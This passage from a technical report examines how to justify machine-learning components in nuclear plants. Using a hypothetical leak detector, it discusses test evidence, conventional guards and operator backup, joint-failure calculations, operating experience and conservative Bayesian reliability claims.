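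Training data from the same plate worked well enough for a different pipe, which contained both saw cuts and fatigue cracks. One model found 262 of 270 flaw images there, with no false calls. Another found 268 of 269 but wrongly flagged 183 of the 327 flaw-free images. An engineer could not have predicted from the plate alone which pipe the training would carry over to.

The failed test also shows a weakness in ENIQ's suggestion to watch the false-call rate as an early warning. ENIQ reasons that an inspection has far more opportunities to make false calls than to miss flaws, so a model's problems with unfamiliar data should show up there first. But the network made no false calls on the pipe with three fatigue cracks. A low false-call rate therefore isn't evidence that the model still works, although a rising rate is a useful sign of trouble.

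In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 500 examples from one of four weld specimens at a time and tested them on the other three. Their abstract reports good results on those three but gives no figures. This is the right kind of experiment, and it would be more useful if several groups ran it on the same specimens. In *Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Nondestructive Examination of Welding Defects*, Sun, Ramuhalli and Jacob (2022) had already identified a need for common data sets. In June 2026, PNNL (2026) was still evaluating an AI tool for screening ultrasonic data.

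### Predicting critical heat flux

Critical heat flux is the rate of heating per unit of surface area at which boiling water abruptly stops cooling the surface well. Above it, the metal cladding around nuclear fuel heats up quickly and may fail. Engineers calculate this limit and keep the fuel below it, so the dangerous error is overestimating the limit.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency organised a comparison of learned models for this calculation. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, reported results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Participants trained the models on a public collection of 24,579 measurements in heated tubes. The organisers tested them on 560 unseen measurements, about 250 of which were outside the range of the public data, and compared the models' errors with those of a standard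 lookup table from 2006.

| Test data | Errors of the best models, compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Public measurements, which include the training data | 3 to 5 times lower |
| Unseen measurements within the public range | 2 to 3 times lower |
| Unseen tubes wider than 16 mm | Up to 2 times lower |
| Unseen flow rates above the public range | No comparison possible |

These are the best results among 48 models, so a licensee that chose its model in advance should expect worse results. Le Corre and colleagues also found that the models disagreed widely where there were no measurements, even within the overall range of the data. Disagreement can therefore help identify where data are missing, but agreement is less informative because all the models were trained on data from the same tubes.

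Water flows and mixes between the rods of a reactor fuel bundle in ways that a single tube can't reproduce. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) applied six models trained on tube data, without retraining, to 4,863 measurements from rod bundles. The models' median errors were between 5% and 8% on tubes and between 15% and 29% on bundles.

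| Method | Median error on tubes | Median error on bundles | Within 25% of the measurement, tubes | Within 25%, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 78% | 54% |
| Table with a learned correction | 6.9% | 15.5% | 88% | 71% |
| Table with a learned correction that also uses the heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Neural network that also uses the heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 94% | 68% |

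The model with the lowest median error on tubes ranked fifth of the six on bundles. A licensee that chose its model by testing on held-out tubes would have made a poor choice for bundles, regardless of the size of the test.

The range checks that an assessor might apply to training data would have caught part of the problem. For 67% of the bundle cases, every input lay within the range of the tube data. But only 49% lay within the combinations of values that the tubes covered, or 36% when heated length was included. The model also receives the "diameter" of a channel between rods and the diameter of a tube as the same input, although they are different physical quantities.

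Part of the extra error does not come from machine learning, because the lookup table's median error also doubled. Furlong and colleagues also had to calculate the local flow conditions, and in one example the assumed amount of mixing between channels changed the calculated safety margin by more than 45%. Most of the learned models were still more accurate than the table on bundles, and all the methods tended to predict a limit that was too low, which is the safer error. The comparison excludes 72 cases, mostly at low flow, in which the flow calculation did not converge, so it provides less evidence about those conditions.

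#### Did the uncertainty bands hold?

A model can also give a band around each prediction, with the bands intended to contain, say, 95% of measurements. The share they actually contain is called the coverage. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that coverage should be consistent across all conditions, because the physics of boiling differs between them. As with miss rates, coverage can be correct on average but seriously inadequate in unusual conditions.

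Cazzola and colleagues compare methods that add uncertainty bands to a finished model with methods that learn the bands during training. Their data come from tubes, so even perfect coverage would not show that the bands hold for fuel. Iskhakov (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, lists uncertainty among the tasks planned for the benchmark's first phase. Le Corre and colleagues presented results on prediction errors and left advanced work on uncertainty, along with more complicated shapes, to the second phase.

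The bundle results allow a crude check. For the learned correction that uses heated length, a fixed band of 25% either side of the measurement contained 94% of the tube predictions, close to a 95% target, but only 57% of the bundle predictions. A band that adapts to unfamiliar inputs might have done better, but if it were calibrated only on tubes, it would need checking on bundles before anyone relied on it.

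A licensee could calibrate a model on some of those bundle measurements, test it on others and claim that its predictions stay within a stated margin for similar fuel. Because that claim would concern an engineering calculation, with an allowance for error built into the plant's limits, it would not show that a model could protect the reactor by itself.

### Diagnosing faults and accidents

Models for diagnosing accidents learn mostly from simulations because experimental data are scarce and expensive, as *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022) explains. That study used a Chinese computer code to simulate coolant leaks in the HPR1000, a modern pressurised water reactor.

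*Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) shows how narrow these tests can be. The researchers used one simulator to generate data for normal operation and three kinds of accident, with 20 break sizes for each kind. Every run began at full power. They recorded 26 signals once a second, then used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.

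The 17,200 records of loss-of-coolant accidents match 20 runs of 860 seconds, with one record per second. If the researchers divided the data by run, the test contained about four breaks of this kind, and diagnosing all four correctly would support only an upper bound of 53% on the error rate. If they divided it by second, the test records were nearly identical to records in the training data. Either way, a high score would apply only to full-power accidents in that simulator, and would not show how accurate the diagnoses would be at half power or in a plant whose sensors respond more slowly than the simulated ones.

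*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tests many more scenarios, but on a different task. Its model quickly approximates a slow accident simulation by predicting how conditions will develop. Each prediction feeds into the next, so errors accumulate. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the errors tended to be larger the further a scenario lay from the training data. The researchers use that distance to decide which scenarios to rerun in the full simulation.

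This is a sensible safeguard for engineers at their desks, who can wait for the slower answer, but operators in a real accident usually can't. The distance is also calculated from the model's own predictions, so a badly wrong prediction might hide how unfamiliar the scenario is.

None of these tests can measure how much accuracy a model loses between a simulator and a real plant, because the test data are simulated too. An assessor of the leak detector would therefore have no measured figure to subtract from its score on simulated leaks. There is also little evidence on failed sensors. Shorthill and colleagues studied one fault, a drifting temperature signal, but presented the experiment as a demonstration of method.

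Weld inspection results weakly suggest that simulated cases may be too easy. In the 2023 trial, all five inspectors found both copies of a simulated flaw, although even the best inspector missed 13 of the 65 flaws. However, the inspectors had received the simulated flaw as a reference example, so they knew what to look for. Two copies of one flaw are also too few to measure any difference in difficulty between simulated and real flaws, let alone between simulated and real leaks.

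A licensee could measure some gaps without waiting for an accident by training a model on one simulator and testing it on another written by a separate team, or by testing it on real but harmless events such as pump trips. The Nuclear Energy Agency has planned a series of benchmarks on signals from research reactors, beginning in November 2025 with data from the PUR-1 reactor. Real signals would include the noise, drift and missing readings that a clean simulation leaves out, but conditions in a small research reactor are very different from those in a power station with a broken pipe.

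### Why inspection can support a stronger claim

| | Weld inspection | Critical heat flux | Faults and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answers | Known flaws in metal | Measurements in heated tubes and bundles | A simulator |
| Size of the test | 40 flaws in the US trial | 4,863 bundle measurements | 1,100 simulated scenarios |
| Measured effect of new conditions | From nearly all flaws found to none, depending on the specimen | Median error rises from 5–8% to 15–29% | No figure for a real plant |
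| Claim the evidence could support | A stated detection rate for flaws of a given size, with a fixed procedure | Errors within a stated margin for similar fuel | Performance on accidents from that simulator |

The inspection test is the smallest in the table, but it has the advantage that the correct answers don't come from the source of the model's training data. A manufacturer puts a crack in a piece of steel, and the qualification body keeps its position secret while the model is tested. If the training data lacked some kind of crack, the body can have one made and add it to the trial. More runs of a simulator that can't produce slow seepage would not expose a similar gap in a model trained on its data.

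Inspectors also control the conditions in which the model works. The procedure fixes the probe, its angles and its movement, so plant data can closely resemble trial data, whereas an accident can begin at any power level, with equipment out for maintenance and sensors already failing. If an inspection result is doubtful, staff can usually scan the weld again before the reactor restarts.

Repeating an inspection with the same model adds less than an independent inspection would. A frozen model gives the same output for the same data, so it could miss the same crack at every outage until the crack grew enough to change the echo. If each inspection misses 10% of cracks, two inspections would together miss 1% only if their misses were independent. A licensee can't multiply the two miss rates without evidence of that independence.

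Trial results may not carry over fully to a plant, because manufactured cracks may reflect sound differently from cracks that grew over decades in service. The saw cuts in some research specimens hardly resemble cracks. Training the Ringhals model on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components reduced this difference. An assessor can examine what remains by comparing echoes from test pieces with echoes from real cracks, a much narrower task than judging whether a simulator has captured everything that matters in an accident.

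The licensee could bring the leak detector closer to this position by building a test loop with real pipes, hot water and the plant's type of sensor, and having a separate team open leaks at times unknown to the supplier. If each trial of slow seepage took a week, the 29 successes needed for a claim of 1 in 10 would take about seven months. The 299 needed for the licensee's claim of 1 in 100 would take nearly six years on one loop. The ventilation around the loop would still differ from the plant's.

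## Backing up the component with guards, monitors and operators

On one test loop, the licensee would need nearly six years to support its claim that the leak detector misses no more than 1 leak in 100, but only seven months to support 1 in 10. Suppose it settles for 1 in 10 and adds a conventional alarm that also misses 1 leak in 10. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 1 in 100. Shorter testing is one reason a justification often shifts from the learned component to the system around it. The other is that the licensee may have no alternative, since Adelard doubts anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone.

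### Three claims about the whole system

In its March 2026 characterisation report, Adelard sets out three claims a licensee could make: that the system tolerates the component's failures, that something else catches them before they do harm, or that the component removes a greater risk than it adds. Most real cases will combine the three.

Tolerance is easiest to show when something conventional limits the output. Suppose a model adjusts a cooling flow, and mechanical stops keep the valve within a range where every position is safe. An assessor then doesn't need to know how often the model is wrong. If the model adjusts several valves, every combination of positions the stops allow has to be safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also pass this test, so the licensee still has to show that the model does the job better than a conventional controller.

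A claim of tolerance can fail because of how people use the output. A model that only analyses logs can't trip a reactor, but an engineer may postpone a repair because of its diagnosis. The licensee could install the leak detector as an extra and make no safety claim for it, but that works only if the crew respond to the existing alarms as quickly as before. If they wait because the new display shows "no leak", the detector has made the plant less safe.

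The claim that a component removes a greater risk than it introduces suits robots better. Suppose a manual survey of a contaminated room gives workers a total dose of 1 millisievert. A robot avoids that dose, but people receive 5 millisieverts retrieving it whenever it gets stuck. The robot reduces the average dose as long as it gets stuck in fewer than one survey in five. A rough estimate of its failure rate may be enough for that comparison, which then informs the ALARP decision.

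### What monitors catch and what they miss

To catch failures, a licensee needs monitors to detect them, guards to limit their effects, or both. Adelard groups monitors by whether they check the component's inputs, internal state or outputs.

An input monitor checks that the component is working in conditions it was developed for. For the leak detector, simple rules could mark the output "unavailable" when humidity is above the training range, when the reactor is below half power, or for an hour after a pump starts. Rules for images are harder to write. If a model works only in good light, Adelard suggests that installing lamps and monitoring the light level may be more practical than judging every picture. The component can still be wrong when its inputs are within limits, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs may miss the same leaks as the classifier.

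Tight limits also cause the detector to miss more leaks. If the rules make it unavailable for 20% of the time, and leaks are equally likely at any time, it will miss that 20% of leaks plus 1% of the rest, or 20.8% in total. The share could be higher, because leaks may be more likely during start-up, when the rules would often apply. Staff could patrol the pipes while the detector is off. A licensee could go further and allow only inputs like those it has tested, but Adelard notes that this would severely limit the benefit of a model, which comes largely from handling untested cases.

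A monitor can check the model's internal state for signs of uncertainty, such as a score near the warning threshold or an answer that changes when the readings change slightly. This could catch some borderline leaks but not slow seepage, because the model will give seepage a steady, low score. Adelard points out that such a monitor usually shares many of the model's weaknesses.

Output monitors work best on components that take actions. Suppose a cooling flow is safe between 70% and 120% of normal, and tests show that a model controls it well between 80% and 110%. Adelard wants normal operation to stay inside both ranges. The guard also has to act early enough for the valve to move, so the licensee might set the guard's limits at 85% and 105%. If most of the expected savings come from flows below 85%, the guard removes most of the model's benefit.

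This kind of guard is of little use for the leak detector. "No leak" is always a permitted output, so a guard can catch a missed leak only if it is a second leak detector. The second detector doesn't have to be as good as the first. If a conventional device were as good, the licensee should install it in place of the machine learning detector.

Checking is much easier when there is time to do it before anyone uses the output. If a model proposes component designs, engineers can check each one with established calculations and discard the bad ones. Adelard thinks even a very high failure rate may be acceptable here, because the engineers need only one good design.

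When a monitor detects a problem during operation, something has to take over from the model. Adelard expects this to be a person in most cases, since a conventional replacement is unlikely to exist.

### How often the component and its backup fail together

A leak goes undetected only if the detector and its backup both miss it:

P(both fail) = P(component fails) × P(guard fails, given that the component failed)

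If the detector misses 1% of leaks and an independent alarm misses 10%, then 0.1% of leaks go unnoticed by both. If the alarm instead misses half of the leaks that the detector misses, 0.5% go unnoticed by both, although the alarm may still miss only 10% of leaks overall.

This can happen simply because some leaks are hard for both to detect. Suppose 95% of leaks are sudden and the detector misses 0.2% of them, while 5% are slow seepage and it misses 16% of those, which makes about 1% overall. The licensee can choose between three alarms, each of which misses 10% of all leaks:

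| Alarm | Sudden leaks missed | Seepage missed | Leaks missed by both detector and alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 10% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Pressure alarm, weak on seepage | 7.4% | 60% | 0.49% |
| Humidity alarm, strong on seepage | 10.4% | 2% | 0.04% |

The calculation assumes that the detector and alarm fail independently within each kind of leak. Even under this assumption, the pressure alarm leaves about twelve times as many leaks undetected as the humidity alarm. A licensee should choose a guard that works well in the cases where the model often fails, even if another guard performs better on average.

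Shared equipment can cancel this advantage. If the humidity alarm and the classifier both miss every leak that occurs while their shared sensor is broken, and the sensor is broken during 0.2% of leaks, the pair will miss at least 0.2% of leaks. Shared power supplies and maintenance errors can have the same effect.

A second learned model is a weak guard for similar reasons. Adelard says developers may be able to make two models differ by changing the order of the training data or training on different parts of it, but both models would still share any mistakes in the requirements or the data.

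#### Evidence about dependence

The licensee can measure dependence directly by exposing the detector and the alarm to the same leaks. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of leaks are missed by both, it would need 2,995 leaks with no joint miss. It could instead collect 29 leaks that the detector missed and show that the alarm caught them all, which would support a value of at most 10% for the second term in the formula. But if the detector misses 1% of leaks, collecting 29 misses would take about 2,900 leaks.

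Engineers can find misses faster by searching for them in the simulator, and can then work out or test how the alarm would respond to each. This works well for discovering a weakness that the guard shares, but less well for proving that there is none, because simulated misses may differ from real ones.

The licensee should also identify everything the detector and the alarm share, from sensors and cables to the staff who calibrate them, and examine what happens when each shared item fails. The case for independence is stronger if the alarm works on a different physical principle, for example by tracking how much water operators add to the circuit, than if it monitors the same room as the detector.

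Without any evidence about dependence, an assessor can rely only on the lower of the two miss rates. The combined figure is therefore 1% for a detector that misses 1% and an alarm that misses 10%, with no credit for the alarm, and 10% for two devices that each miss 10%.

### Can operators be the backup?

Adelard expects most nuclear uses of AI to keep a person "in the loop" to approve all decisions, or at least the important ones. It warns that this may not be enough, comparing the operator to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who must notice unsafe driving in time to stop the car. A safety claim that operators will correct the leak detector therefore needs evidence that they would notice an error, work out what was wrong and make the plant safe in time. If each of these three steps has a 90% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the operators will succeed only about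 73% of the time.

#### Trials with control-room crews

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes the most realistic experiment on automation in a nuclear control room. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scope plant simulator with different degrees of automation. The experiment tested the "lumberjack" model, in which more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with automation, and their performance on tasks involving a failure did not get worse. These results are encouraging, but the experiment may not have tested the right failure.

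Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that a plant valve had failed, not the computerised procedures the crews relied on. They also noted that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings followed the pattern the lumberjack model predicts. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had supported the model, but they conceded that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

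The objection about the valve matters most for the leak detector, because an assessor needs to know what crews do when their aid is wrong, and this experiment didn't include a case where the aid was wrong.

Other nuclear trials have the same gap. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in which 32 graduate students made fewer wrong decisions, with less mental effort, when a support system helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. An assessor would also want to know how the students responded when the system identified the wrong procedure. Idaho National Laboratory tested an operator support system in two studies with three licensed crews. Three crews are enough to reveal a confusing display but too few to show how often crews would accept a wrong diagnosis.

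#### What people do with wrong advice

Medicine has better data on how wrong suggestions affect human judgment. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

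For the very experienced readers, a joint-failure calculation should use the 55% of wrong suggestions that they failed to correct. An analyst who used their 18% error rate when the suggestions were right would underestimate joint failure by a factor of three. The figures don't transfer to a control room, where the task is different and a whole crew is watching. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, and operators who see an error once in several years would have less reason to be suspicious.

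Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may help. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers gave their own answer first. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by only 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). On the overall figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. But a higher average would do little for safety if the wrong answers concerned the most dangerous cases.

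Pilots have shown a similar tendency. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested three designs of an AI aid for choosing an alternative airport. In one scenario, the aid recommended an airport that pilots should not have chosen without considering traffic. One of eight pilots made that mistake without AI, compared with six, four and three of eight using the three designs. With groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to explain by chance.

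The effort of checking also affects whether operators correct the component's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. In a plant, checking for a leak may mean sending someone in protective clothing into a hot room.

#### Time to take over

There is even less evidence about timing. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring a plant, and whether a generation that has never done anything else will have the skills. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu studied a related problem by having 36 people respond to an alarm during a four-hour session in a simulated nuclear control room. They varied when the alarm came and what distractions were available. A licensee could run the same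 kind of session with its own crews and a detector that gives wrong outputs, and measure how long the crews take to isolate the pipe after the leak starts.

The licensee has to compare that time with the time available. Suppose the crew must isolate a leak within 60 minutes. If the warning comes after 40 minutes, the check takes 10 and the isolation takes 15, they will finish five minutes late even if no one makes a mistake.

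### What this does to human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task, so that engineers can include those failures when they calculate the plant's overall risk. An analyst typically starts with a basic error probability, adjusts it for conditions such as stress or time pressure, and raises it if the error is linked to an earlier failure.

When operators back up a learned component, how strongly their errors depend on its failures may matter more than any other factor. In THERP, a long-established method for estimating human error, a task that normally fails 1% of the time fails about 15% of the time if it depends moderately on an earlier task that failed, and about 50% of the time if the dependence is high. If a detector misses 1% of leaks and the crew would normally miss 1% too, the chance that both miss a leak is 0.01% with no dependence,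 0.15% with moderate dependence and 0.5% with high dependence, a 50-fold range. THERP's levels describe one human action following another, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, suits an operator following a classifier.

The NRC lists dependency and errors of commission among the key gaps in its data on human reliability. An error of commission is a harmful action, such as isolating a sound cooling pipe because of a false warning. *Report 5*, an unsigned online summary, concludes that three established methods all need extending to handle AI advice. It recommends that analysts add branches to their models for whether the advice was right and whether the operators followed it. It also reports that, as of April 2026, there were no data from nuclear trials of AI for those branches.

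Adelard points out that analysts also need a clear definition of success. For example, they can't say whether a crew made an error by ignoring a warning about a weeping valve until someone decides whether a weeping valve counts as a leak.

Simulator exercises could supply some of the missing numbers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations regularly test whether staff rely too much on AI. For the leak detector, instructors could start a slow leak while the display showed "no leak" and the other instruments behaved normally. If crews found the leak in time in all 29 of 29 independent drills, the licensee could claim with 95% confidence that they would miss no more than 10% of such leaks. The instructors would have to hide the drills among ordinary exercises, because crews who expect the detector to fail will watch it more closely.

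Asking crews how well they would cope is a poor way to find out. According to *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, crews can trust automation too much or too little, and may then misjudge their own performance.

### Does bounding only move the uncertainty?

Relying on the surrounding system could make modest uses of machine learning justifiable now. Bye argues that if a component has limited inputs and outputs, and conventional systems back it up, the safety claim may rest on those systems. Adelard reaches a similar view in its route map for components whose failures conventional guards and monitors can mostly catch. A possible objection is that this only moves the uncertainty to the guard and the operator. Adelard lists as a research question how much risk guards and monitors can remove.

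Mechanical stops on a valve do reduce the uncertainty. They have a specification, engineers can test them like any other hardware, and they limit the valve's movement regardless of the model's output. The second term in the joint-failure formula is then close to the failure rate of the stops. The licensee still has to show, through ordinary engineering, that every valve position the stops allow is safe.

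The objection is much stronger when the backup is a person. Operators have no specification either, their performance depends on what the component shows them, and the best figures on how people respond to wrong advice come from radiologists. If a safety case relies on operators to correct a learned component but they haven't been tested with wrong outputs, the rate at which they fail to correct it is also unmeasured.

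The leak detector with a conventional alarm falls between these cases, and reversing the formula can make the licensee's task easier. The chance that both miss a leak is also the chance that the alarm misses it, multiplied by the chance that the detector misses a leak the alarm has missed. If each of these chances is 10%, the pair misses 1% of leaks, which is the rate the licensee originally wanted to claim for the detector alone.

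This version is easier to test because the alarm follows a written rule, so engineers can work out which leaks it will miss. These might be leaks where ventilation carries the moisture away before humidity reaches the set value. A separate team could create 29 such leaks on the test loop. If the detector caught them all, the licensee could claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 10% of leaks of this kind. Even at a week per leak, the trial would take about seven months instead of nearly six years. If the licensee also has 95% confidence in the alarm's figure, it has at least 90% confidence in the 1% figure for the pair.

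The 29 leaks must be a fair sample of those the alarm misses. Whether they are is still a matter of judgement, though about a narrower class of leaks than before. The licensee would have to repeat the trial after retraining the detector, and perhaps after changing the alarm's set value, since a new set value changes which leaks the alarm misses. The licensee would also need evidence from drills to claim that someone would act on the warning and isolate the pipe.

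## Learning from operation and incidents

In the plant, the leak detector can encounter problems that nobody thought to create on a test loop. Its operating experience, the record of how it behaves in service, can therefore include incidents that reveal failures nobody foresaw. The record can also help an assessor support a reliability figure once the detector has caught enough leaks.

Suppose the detector misses a leak because cleaners had just hosed down the floor and made the whole room humid. One report of this is enough to add wet floors to the hazard analysis, both at that plant and at others with similar detectors. But nobody can tell from one report how often the detector misses leaks. Three misses reported across ten plants would be a miss rate of 10% if the plants had 30 leaks, but 0.1% if they had 3,000. To estimate reliability, plants need to record exposure (the number of leaks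 or the hours of operation) as well as failures.

Incident reporting has a good record in other industries. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point to aviation, where operators must report severe incidents and accident rates have fallen for decades. Aircraft and pilot training also improved over that period, so reporting can't explain the whole decline.

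### What the incident records hold

The main international collection of event reports from nuclear plants is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Countries choose which events to submit, generally those with lessons for others, and only participants can read the full reports.

US licensee event reports are public, and a federal rule defines which events plants must report. The rule requires each report to give the cause and the make and model of each failed component. The report need not say whether the component used machine learning, so anyone looking for machine-learning failures has to search the narratives. Plants also don't generally have to report the failure of one component if redundant equipment could still do the job. If a machine-learning detector missed a leak that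 a conventional alarm caught, the plant might never report the miss.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also ran a project called COMPSIS, which collected reports of failures in computer-based safety equipment from 2005 to 2011. Plants had little reason to install learned components in those years.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor cover many industries but rely heavily on news reports. A missed leak in a plant room would reach the news only if it caused harm or somebody disclosed it. These collections also don't count the occasions when similar equipment worked.

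Finding no nuclear machine-learning failures in these collections would therefore mean little, especially as so few plants use learned components for anything important. A dedicated nuclear collection still seems some way off. In March 2026, Adelard listed working out how to collect operating experience for safety cases as a research priority for the next one to two years. Adelard also names incidents that erode confidence as a possible obstacle to adopting AI. Suppliers therefore have a motive not to disclose their own incidents, though a licensee could make disclosure a condition of purchase.

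### Waiting for 299 leaks

If each reactor had one leak every ten years on average, pooling the records of 100 reactors would reduce the wait for 299 leaks from 2,990 years to about 30. With 400 reactors, roughly the world's fleet, the wait would still be about seven and a half years. Every plant would also have to run the same model with equivalent sensors throughout.

Pooling also hides differences between plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. In a pool of 100 reactors, each contributes about three leaks in 30 years. If unusual ventilation makes the detector at one plant miss half its leaks, it has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three,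 so the pooled record could be perfect even though that plant had a poor detector. The licensee there would need local evidence, such as a comparison of its ventilation and sensors with those at the other plants.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who starts with no other knowledge of a system should give it only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. By this reasoning, if the leak detector goes three months without a false warning, it has a 50% chance of going another three.

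Very strong reliability claims would take impractically long to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

These limits don't rule out a claim of 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. In their example, if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a month would need 16 days. The exception partly applies to the leak detector, because a test loop that produces one leak a week does so about 520 times as often as a plant that has one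 every ten years.

The plant's own record is therefore more useful for checking the tests than for replacing them. If the detector misses only 1 leak in 100, it has about a 3% chance of missing at least one of the first three real leaks. A miss that early would be a good reason to re-examine the test loop.

### Running the detector without authority

A licensee can collect experience before anyone relies on the detector. It connects the detector to the live sensors and records the output without showing it to the operators, which engineers often call shadow running. The existing alarms continue to protect the plant, so a miss adds no risk.

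Hiding the output also makes it easier to tell whether the detector was right. Salako and Muhammad illustrate the difficulty using a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and may get it wrong. When nobody acts on the output, later events can often show whether it was correct.

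They describe the log needed for such a judgement, which records the software version, inputs, operating conditions and output for each decision. Analysts then add the correct answer, using a rule they wrote in advance and without looking at the classifier's score. For the leak detector, the rule might combine the plant's water balance with an inspection of the pipes at the next shutdown.

The rule must not depend too heavily on the existing alarm. Suppose that alarm catches 90% of leaks, and the detector misses 2% of those and 30% of the rest. The detector's true miss rate is

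0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 30% = 4.8%

but a log that counts only the leaks the alarm found would show 2%. The missing leaks are the ones for which the plant most needs a second detector. Inspections at shutdown would recover some of them, though a small leak may have stopped by then.

A year of shadow running would show how the detector performs in a humid summer, with drifting sensors and during routine maintenance, and how many false warnings it gives. It would probably provide no evidence about missed leaks, because at the assumed leak rate there is a 90% chance that no leak occurs in a year. It would not test the operators either, because they never see the warnings.

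### When the model changes

Retraining produces a different model, so the old model's count of leaks caught no longer applies directly. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a bad repair to ordinary software can do unlimited damage to its reliability, and they saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards. Bishop and colleagues (2022) add that repeated attempts to correct a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without ever improving.

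After a failure and a repair, one established approach is to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) credits this approach to Littlewood and Wright, who showed in 1997 that it is more conservative than discarding the earlier record and starting again.

Starting the count again after a learned component is retrained isn't always the more cautious choice. Suppose the detector misses the 100th leak and the supplier retrains it. Starting again requires 299 more leaks without a miss, while keeping the record, with its one miss, requires about 473 leaks in total, or 373 more. If the miss came at the 250th leak, keeping the record would require only 223 more, which would be too lenient if retraining had made the detector worse. An assessor who can't rule this out should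 ask for the larger number.

Recordings of real leaks remain useful when the model changes. If several plants store the raw sensor signals from every leak, the supplier can test each new version on them in minutes. If a new version misses leaks that the previous one caught, this would need to be explained before anyone installed it. The plants should keep some recordings out of the supplier's training data for these tests.

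### Adding what the assessor already believes

Because there are so few real leaks, most of an assessor's confidence has to come from other sources, such as the development process and the trials. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. The assessor expresses the earlier beliefs as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and updates it as results arrive. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution, and one chosen for convenience may determine the result.

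Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less from the assessor, who makes only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 200". The calculation then uses the worst prior distribution that agrees with those statements. Adelard proposed the method for AI in its 2021 review for ONR, and considered it consistent with the SAPs because they call for a margin of conservatism.

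The method has roots in the licensing of Sizewell B. Its software-based protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After a wider review of the plant's safety case, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that the argument at one stage seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as true, and they work out when such reasoning holds.

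Without any operating evidence, it hardly ever does. If an assessor has doubt *x* that the pfd is at most *y*, the worst possibility is that a system that breaks the claim fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

*x* + *y* − *xy*

To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 with a belief that the true figure is at most 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in that belief. For the leak detector, 90% confidence in a miss rate of at most 1 in 200 gives an upper bound of 0.1 + 0.005 − 0.0005, or 10.45%, on the probability of a miss, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt about the miss rate.

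Strigini (2025) gave a similar example in a workshop talk. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. Someone who boards a newly certified model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 of an accident on that flight.

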